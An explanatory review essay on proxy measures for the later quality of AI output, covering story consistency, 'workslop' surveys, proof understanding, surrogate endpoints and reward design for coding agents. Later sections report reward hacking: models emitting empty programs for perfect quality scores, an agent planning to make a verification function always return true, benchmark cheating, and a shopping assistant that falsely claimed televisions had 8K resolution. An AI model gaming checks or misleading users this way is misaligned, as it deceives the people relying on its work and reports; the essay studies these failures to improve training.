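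They used this method to compare two kinds of memory. One system rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter, so a detail that seems minor at the time can drop out before it matters. The other, NSTAgent, keeps a list of each character's current situation, past events and unresolved plot points, such as a clue the story hasn't explained yet. It updates individual entries and can look up earlier chapters. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words in the final part of the story.

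| Model | Memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | NSTAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | NSTAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two systems were equally good at 10,000 words and differed only in longer stories. A test that stopped at the usual length would have shown no benefit. The last column covers 50 prompts instead of 100, so the apparent improvement from 50,000 to 100,000 words may not be real.

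These rates are tens of times higher than the best ones in *Lost in Stories*, but GPT-5.6 Luna is unlikely to be 60 times less consistent than GPT-5. The two studies used different judges, and the totals seem to depend more on the judge than on the writer, so only comparisons within one study are very informative. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that longer stories usually carry a higher risk of contradictions, but that some models had fewer per word at 12,000 words than at 3,000.

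Li and colleagues note that their checker would count a contradiction as an error even if it was deliberate, for instance to set up a surprise ending. The counts also don't measure how much each error bothers readers, so a mistake about a character's eye colour counts as much as placing the murderer in another city at the time of the murder.

### Polished work that colleagues have to repair

At work, the person who discovers a flaw in a document is often not the person who sent it. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, so the recipient has to do the missing thinking. Their data come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers that BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab ran in August and September 2025.

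BetterUp reports that 40% of the workers it surveyed had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. It puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 people.

Those last two figures don't match as stated. $186 a month for each of 10,000 employees comes to $22.3 million a year. The total is close to $9 million only if the cost applies to the 40% who received workslop, so $186 must be the cost per recipient.

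Slashdot's *AI-Generated 'Workslop' Is Destroying Productivity* also reports that workers said 15.4% of the content they receive is workslop, which is harder to reconcile with the $186 figure. At $50 an hour, $186 pays for 3.7 hours of work, or about two incidents. If two incidents made up 15.4% of what somebody receives, that person would receive only about 13 pieces of content a month. Respondents must have had different things in mind when they answered the two questions.

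The sample size is also unclear, since BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives a different figure, 1,004. Fortune (2025) described the survey as ongoing, which may explain the difference.

Even with consistent figures, a survey like this can't establish the cost. People rarely time how long they spend on a bad report, and the worst cases are the easiest to remember. The estimate also leaves out the time senders saved by using AI, and recipients would have spent some of the two hours reading and checking even a competent report.

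It can't establish the cause either. Recipients usually have to guess whether a colleague used AI, and they may be quicker to suspect it when the work is bad. The definition covers only poor AI work, so there is no figure for poor work that people wrote themselves. Employees were producing bad memos and slides long before AI, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes. Without AI, someone who sends an empty report might have written an empty one themselves, or sent none at all.

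In a follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) blame management rather than the technology. They may be right, but a survey of recipients can't settle it. BetterUp also presents its own platform as the solution to these leadership problems.

*ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?*, a November 2026 article on the Israeli news site Walla, reported an international study in which about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' poor AI output. The two surveys asked different questions, so this doesn't show that the problem has grown since the 40% figure.

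A company survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) has a better design. Employees reported how many hours each AI tool had saved or lost them in the past work week, which is easier to remember than a month, and how much time they had lost to colleagues' material, so savings and losses can be compared. But the 412 respondents were only 15.8% of the company's employees, and they too had to guess which material came from AI.

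An experiment could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning which senders may use AI, giving the results to recipients who don't know whether AI was used, and timing the recipients' later work. Borg and colleagues did this for code in their handover experiment, except that the first developers chose whether to use AI.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) explains how the sender can save time while everyone together loses it. In its model, a worker who overestimates the AI's reliability by a factor of m looks faster but causes a total loss of

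κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.

Suppose one draft in five contains an error, finding it takes 20 minutes on average, and an error that the sender misses costs a colleague five hours. If the sender checks for t minutes, the chance of missing an error is e^(−t/20), and the expected cost to both people is

t + 0.2 × 300 × e^(−t/20)

The total is lowest when the sender checks for 22 minutes, which leaves the colleague with an expected loss of 20 minutes, for a total of 42. A sender who believes errors are three times rarer than they are will see no point in checking. Skipping the check saves the sender 22 minutes but raises the colleague's expected loss to 60, so the total is 18 minutes higher, as the formula gives for m = 3. A study that timed only the sender would report the 22 minutes as a gain from AI.

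In the model, senders care about their colleagues' time as much as their own. Many real senders probably don't, so they would check too little even if they judged the AI correctly. The paper's only experiment used an AI reviewer to check AI drafts against companies' financial filings, so it doesn't show how people behave.

### What a correct proof is good for

A proof that a computer has checked is correct, which is more than hidden tests can ever establish about a program. But mathematicians also use proofs to solve other problems, and two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in how much they help with this.

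Take the rule that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. One proof checks that the rule holds for 1 and that, if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. This proof is valid, but it requires knowing the rule in advance. Another proof pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. From 1 to 100, this gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. The same method works for 3, 7, 11 and 15, which form two pairs that each add up to 18. A proof checker accepts both proofs, but only the second helps a reader work out how to add up other evenly spaced numbers.

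In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. In the terms used for code, a solved problem is the result at delivery, and understanding is much of its latent quality.

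Other mathematicians had made similar arguments that summer. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, calls for action on the challenges that AI poses for mathematical research. Harris, who co-wrote the declaration, describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026).

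In a statement quoted by the University of Edinburgh, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who endorsed the declaration, compares mathematical ideas to children, who have to grow over years. He says he therefore thinks about these ideas without using AI.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, draws on William Thurston's view that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Collas calls the results that machines now produce the "residue" of mathematical work rather than its product, but says the economics of the field confused the two long before AI. If so, AI companies are partly copying a measure of success that mathematicians already used.

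A proof can also be valuable for its result alone. Mathematicians often rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read, and for that purpose an unreadable proof is as good as a beautiful one. Once people know that a statement is true, they can stop looking for a counterexample, and it may be worth looking for a simpler proof, which an AI system might also find. How much of a proof's value lies in the understanding it gives therefore depends on what later mathematicians want from it, just as the latent quality of a program depends on which changes people request.

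Shared libraries of computer-checked proofs could provide some evidence. The best known is mathlib, which is written in the proof language Lean. People review contributions to mathlib before adding them. Researchers could count how many AI-written proofs the reviewers accept and how many later proofs use each result.

A later proof in Lean uses only the statement of an earlier theorem and the definitions behind it, so a useful theorem with a tangled proof could be reused thousands of times. A high reuse count would mean that somebody had chosen and phrased a helpful statement, not that anyone had learned from the proof. When the library's definitions change and the proof no longer compiles, somebody has to repair it, and the time this takes would directly measure the proof's maintainability.

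None of this is possible if the proof or the method stays private. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that technology companies often keep key details to themselves. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

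## What happens when a proxy for later quality becomes the target

The Fields Medalists who criticised AI companies in September 2026 objected to the use of a proxy, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Developers who want AI systems to write maintainable code also need a proxy, because the code may not be changed for months and training needs a score much sooner. Structural metrics, analyser warnings and AI judges all provide such scores. Training on a score helps only if the score predicts later quality before training and still predicts it after training has raised the score.

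### When an early measure can replace a later one

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. A trial that waits to see which patients become disabled can take years, so they look for an early measurement that can stand in for the outcome, which they call a surrogate endpoint. Prentice gave the standard definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the surrogate has to predict the true outcome and also capture all of the treatment's effect on it. If Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and A the treatment, the second condition is, in simplified form,

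P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

In words, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction.

*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* uses a common four-part test to check whether a surrogate captures a multiple sclerosis drug's whole effect on an outcome. The surrogate is the number of relapses in the first year, and the outcome is lasting disability by the end of the second year. The drug must reduce both, the two must be correlated, and the drug's effect on disability must no longer be statistically significant after adjusting for relapses. The last condition is weak because a small trial may fail to detect the effect that remains. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls capturing the whole effect a very high and probably unrealistic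 standard.

Athey and colleagues therefore combine several early measurements into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome. They fit the prediction on older data that include both the early measurements and the outcome. They then run a short experiment, predict the outcome for each participant, and compare the average prediction with and without the treatment. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this:

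- Unconfoundedness: nothing else explains the difference between the treated and untreated groups. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: the early measurements and background facts capture everything the treatment does to the outcome, as in Prentice's condition.
- Comparability: the early measurements predict the outcome in the experiment as they did in the older data.

Adding more early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, because they capture more of the ways the treatment works. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a hidden factor may affect both the early measurements and the outcome, which leads to overestimates. In programming, job difficulty could be such a factor, since easy jobs tend to produce simple code and easy later requests. The paper also describes the surrogate paradox, in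 which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. For example, a product change might increase current use but reduce how many users stay.

A surrogate index can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared one with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. However, choosing whom to treat by directly maximising revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

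Companies often use a cruder proxy, the "autosurrogate", which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes as the short-term effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. For example, a team is using an autosurrogate if it assumes that every ten analyser warnings it removes will save an hour of maintenance.

### How training can break the link

Suppose simple programs survive a later change 70% of the time and complex ones 50% of the time. At first, an AI system writes simple programs 40% of the time, so its overall survival rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%. Its developers then train it to score well on simplicity, and the share of simple programs rises to 90%. If those two survival rates held, the overall rate would rise to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%.

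But the system can also raise its score by splitting long functions into arbitrary pieces. If half of the newly simple programs are of this kind and still survive only 50% of the time, the true result is 63%:

| Programs after training | Share of all programs | Survival rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have been simple anyway | 40% | 70% | 28 points |
| Newly simple, with a better structure | 25% | 70% | 17.5 points |
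| Newly simple, with functions only split | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Still complex | 10% | 50% | 5 points |

The developers get half the improvement they expected. Comparability has failed, because programs that score as simple now survive about 64% of the time instead of 70%. The developers could not detect this from the old data or the new scores.

Overall survival could even fall below the original 58%, while the simplicity score more than doubles, if arbitrary splitting makes code harder to follow and the split programs survive less than 30% of the time. This would be a surrogate paradox. Alternatively, simple programs may originally have survived more often only because they do easier jobs. In that case, even a real improvement in structure would leave survival at 58%.

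Coding agents have shown signs of both problems. Most of the agents that Chapados and colleagues tested lowered erosion mainly by splitting functions. Orlanski and colleagues prompted for tidier code and got it, but later success did not improve. Patel and colleagues found that structural metrics did not explain the later failures they studied.

The developers in the example could check their training by requesting later changes to a random sample of the new programs. With about 370 programs, the margin of error would be five points, just enough to tell 63% from 68%. They would have to repeat the check after further training, because the system might find other ways to raise the score.

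### Better techniques or just more attempts?

Developers can also try to raise a quality score without training the model. They can ask it to plan first, have it criticise its own code, or send it an analyser's warnings to fix. Many studies report that such techniques work. Kadam extracted 737 results from 628 studies, and 76% of those results showed an improvement on the targeted measure. But many of the techniques call a model several times per task, and the studies often compare them with a single attempt.

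A fairer comparison is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n independent solutions and a program picks one. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of being tidy, and the program can recognise tidy code. The chance that at least one of four attempts is tidy is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A technique that uses four calls to produce tidy code 60% of the time has twice the success rate of a single attempt but a lower one than picking the best of four.

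Kadam compared ten techniques, including best-of-n, with a single attempt on four models. For best-of-n, a program discarded solutions that failed the example tests in the task description and ranked the rest by the number and severity of their analyser warnings. The table shows the results for one model, Gemma 4 31B. Every technique except the single attempt had a budget of four calls. The last column gives the average score from an AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 5.

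| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Asking for quality | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 |
| Planning first | 23.6 | 9.0 | 4.03 |
| Criticising and revising its own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 |
| Separate AI reviewer | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.16 |
| Retrieving style guides and examples | 20.1 | 8.6 | 4.16 |
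| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Fixing analyser warnings | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

All the techniques produce fewer issues than the single attempt, but most produce more than best-of-four. The issue counts are biased towards best-of-four, because it chooses its solutions partly with the analysers that produce those counts. Kadam therefore gives more weight to cognitive complexity, the judge's score and two security tests, which play no part in the choice. On these measures, each of the five techniques listed between the single attempt and best-of-four was significantly better than best-of-four in at most three of 16 comparisons.

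Planning, retrieval and asking for quality each take only one call, so Kadam spent the remaining calls on more attempts and picked the best by the same ranking. Choosing among extra attempts accounts for much of these methods' apparent benefit, since asking for quality in a single call increased the number of issues.

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. On their main target, one was significantly better than best-of-n, 22 were significantly worse, and 43 were too close to call. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two apparent winners. Many of the 43 may still have a small benefit, because the margins of error were several points wide. Techniques that revise code also often stopped early and used about 60% of their budgeted calls on average, which gave best-of-n an advantage in the main experiment.

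Fixing analyser warnings is the clearest case of a score that improved more than the code did. In each round, the model received up to three warnings, and its revision counted only if it reduced the warnings and still passed the example tests. This removed more than 60% of the maintainability issues for every model. Yet the judge rated the resulting code lower than the best-of-four code for all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed for three of the four.

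The technique did not make the code worse than a single attempt, though. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the repaired code higher than the single attempt for three of the four models. Human raters saw no clear difference between the repaired code and best-of-four, scoring the repaired code 0.14 points lower with a margin of error of 0.26. The repairs probably do little harm, but a team that judged them by the analyser would greatly overestimate their benefit.

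Best-of-n can have the same problem, because it also selects by a proxy. As Kadam increased the number of attempts, the chosen solutions had fewer warnings, but with both Gemma models they passed fewer hidden tests on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. With more attempts to choose from, the program is more likely to find a wrong solution that the analyser doesn't flag.

Kadam's evidence concerns how analysers, judges and human readers rate code. The human raters included Kadam and colleagues from the same company, and they mainly read the code rather than changed it. The experiment therefore shows that the proxies disagree once a technique targets one of them, but it doesn't show which proxy best predicts how later work on the code will go.

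### Perfect scores for empty programs

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a proxy than prompting does because it repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever earned a reward. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* introduces REAL, a method that rewards a model based on automatic analysis of its code. Kadam reports that when the reward covered only quality, the model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. In another study Kadam reviewed, effectively empty output had a perfect Maintainability Index and no code smells.

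Rewarding correct behaviour as well as cleanliness can stop a model from leaving the file empty, but this depends on how the two scores are combined. Suppose the reward is the average of the share of tests passed and a cleanliness score from 0 to 1. A working program with a cleanliness of 0.6 gets 0.8, while an empty file, which is perfectly clean but passes no tests, gets 0.5. But on a task the model can't solve, an honest attempt with the same cleanliness fails every test and gets only 0.3, so the model still scores higher by leaving the file empty. Multiplying the two scores removes that advantage, because the empty file then gets 0.

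Kadam's reinforcement learning run gave a reward only if the code passed the tests and had no warnings. The two Gemma models did not collapse into trivial answers, and their code had about half as many issues as single attempts by the untrained models. For Gemma 4 31B, however, the judge rated the trained model's code about the same as the best of four attempts by the untrained model. The trained model also scored 7.7 points lower on HumanEval+ than the untrained model did in a single attempt. The loss didn't appear on programming contests held after the model's training data ended, so it may be specific to HumanEval+, which was probably in that data.

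A model can also cheat on the tests. Kadam cites a training run in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true, and a benchmark on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers would pass both the tests and the analyser, but the next programmer would have to replace all of it.

Less extreme gaming is harder to notice. In one study Kadam describes, reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had satisfied the security analyser CodeQL. In Kadam's comparison of published techniques, 23 of the 29 that targeted security triggered a rule-based detector less often than best-of-n did, but only six produced more code that was both secure and working. Kadam recommends requiring that code pass tests and evaluating it with a different instrument from the one that guided the training. The second instrument has to stay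 out of the reward, or models will learn to satisfy it too.

### Rating advice after its consequences

An alternative is to delay the rating until the consequences are visible. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with AI shopping assistants in *RLHS*. Companies often train such assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A customer who rates a conversation when it ends has to guess whether the purchase will turn out well, and the assistant can influence that guess.

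In the experiment, a shop offers three products, and the assistant can see all their features but the customer cannot. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution. With ordinary feedback, the customer rates the assistant after deciding what to buy, while with hindsight simulation, the customer first learns whether the chosen television has 8K resolution. An AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes during training.

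Liang and colleagues also measured how well each decision served the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $2,000 when the cheapest costs $1,500 scores 0.75.

Training on immediate ratings taught one assistant, based on Llama-2-7b, to please customers while misleading them. Its ratings reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. An assistant trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings instead led to a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher benefit, 0.18.

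The researchers then recruited 200 people for a similar shopping task, using assistants based on Llama-3-8B:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

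Someone who graded the two assistants at delivery would have rated them equally good. The participants were following assigned requirements and weren't spending their own money, but the difference is large and agrees with the simulated results.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own much smaller model, the customers' benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that errors in the simulation don't encourage deception as long as they don't depend on what the assistant says. The simulator determines whether the television has 8K resolution without seeing the conversation, so the assistant can't influence its answer.

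This protection would be much harder to keep for code. To predict whether a later change will succeed, a simulator has to read the program, which the agent wrote. The agent could learn to write confident comments and impressive names that raise the simulator's estimate. Running a real successor on the code is safer, because a comment can't make a broken function pass its tests.

The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues discount each later step by a factor γ, so a benefit t steps away counts γᵗ as much as one now. If the simulation stops after N steps, the omitted steps can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two systems. With 50 steps, that limit is under 0.5% for γ = 0.9 but about 60% for γ = 0.99. Grading a television recommendation requires looking only one purchase ahead, but grading a program that people will maintain for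 a decade requires a γ close to 1 and therefore a very long simulation. Liang and colleagues also say that complex processes with many stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

### Rewarding an agent for its successor's success

For code, the delayed reward could come from actual modification tasks. An agent writes a program x, and a successor a then attempts K later changes to separate copies of it. The reward is

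R(x) = C(x) × [V(x, m₁, a) + … + V(x, m_K, a)] / K

where C is 1 if the program passes its original tests and 0 if it does not, and V is the value of the result of each change. The average is an estimate of the program's latent quality, so training would aim at something much closer to the real goal than a count of warnings.

Researchers have built or proposed parts of such a system. In *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025), a model learns to write review comments, and one version of its reward depends on how well a second model can turn each comment into revised code. With this reward, the comments became easier for the second model to implement. The output is a comment rather than a program, but the reward still comes from a successor's work. This reward has a loophole, because a comment that spells out the new code would be very easy to implement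 but might explain nothing to a human.

*SWE-Edit* (2026) comes closer to grading code on later results, but only as a proposal. Its system has a main agent and a separate model that edits files. The researchers train the editing model by comparing its edits with known correct ones, but they suggest rewarding it instead for the main agent's eventual success. This could teach it to make edits that are easier to verify and debug.

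In *MURPHY* (2025), a model attempts a problem, sees the test results and tries again. The first attempt earns credit if it leads to a successful revision. This improved success by up to six percentage points over earlier methods that also used test results. But all the attempts concern the same request, so the method trains a model to recover from errors rather than to prepare for new requirements. The EvoScore that Chen and colleagues use for evaluation could also serve as a reward, but it has the same limitation.

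A reward based on later changes would require a lot of compute. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) notes that running code already takes far more compute per attempt than checking it without running it, and this reward also requires a successor to write each change. If training compares eight programs for each task and tests each one with five later changes, it needs 40 successor runs in addition to the original eight. That is six times the compute if every run uses the same amount.

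A score based on five changes would also be noisy. Suppose again that one program has a 70% chance of surviving each change and another has a 50% chance, independently. After one change, the better program scores higher 35% of the time and lower 15%, and they tie half the time. After five changes, it scores higher 64% of the time and lower 16%. Even after 20, the worse program scores higher about 7% of the time. Training averages over thousands of comparisons, so it can tolerate some of this noise, but the real difference may be far smaller than 20 points. In the paired experiments, agent code that passed its tests lowered later success by only about zero to five points.

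There may often be no signal to learn from. Many training methods, including the one MURPHY builds on, compare several attempts at a task and learn from the differences in their rewards. If the successor fails every time, all the attempts get zero reward and the model learns nothing. *Tev* (2026) reports that this is most common at the start of training on long tasks, when the model is weakest and needs guidance most.

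It is also hard to tell which of the agent's decisions deserve credit for the result. *SWE-MILE* (2026) points out that a final test result doesn't show what each action contributed, even within one task. It scores progress along the way, using how much of the relevant code the agent has explored and the results of tests run in the background. Each action is credited with the change in this score, so an agent that undoes its work and repeats it gains nothing overall. But the score is also a proxy, and an agent might explore more files than it needs. Nobody has an equally natural measure of progress towards a change that has not been requested yet.

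A later change can fail for reasons unrelated to design. Pan and colleagues traced most of the later problems with agent code to tests that were already failing. Agents rewarded for later success would therefore mainly learn to avoid bugs, which developers could teach with far fewer resources by using stronger tests at delivery. To teach better structure, developers would have to set later tasks only for programs that pass thorough tests, and accept the weaker signal that remains.

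The choice of later tasks creates more opportunities for gaming. If the requests are predictable, an agent can build the requested features in advance or add flexibility that nobody else will use. If the successor is always the same model, the agent may learn conventions that suit that model but confuse people. Developers can reduce both risks by keeping the requests hidden, drawing them from real project histories and varying the successors. But people made the requests in those histories for human-written programs, and they might have asked for different changes if the first version had been different.

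*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which draws on experience training coding agents, describes a tension between making rewards faithful to the real goal, practical to use widely, and resistant to gaming. It recommends learning from users' feedback because it reflects how an agent behaves in real work. This feedback doesn't depend on a simulated future, but it can take months to arrive, as with the repairs that Patel, Liao and colleagues collected. By then, developers may have replaced the model that wrote the code. They could still use the repairs to fit a surrogate index for the next model, as long as the early measurements predict later trouble in its code as well as they did in the old model's.
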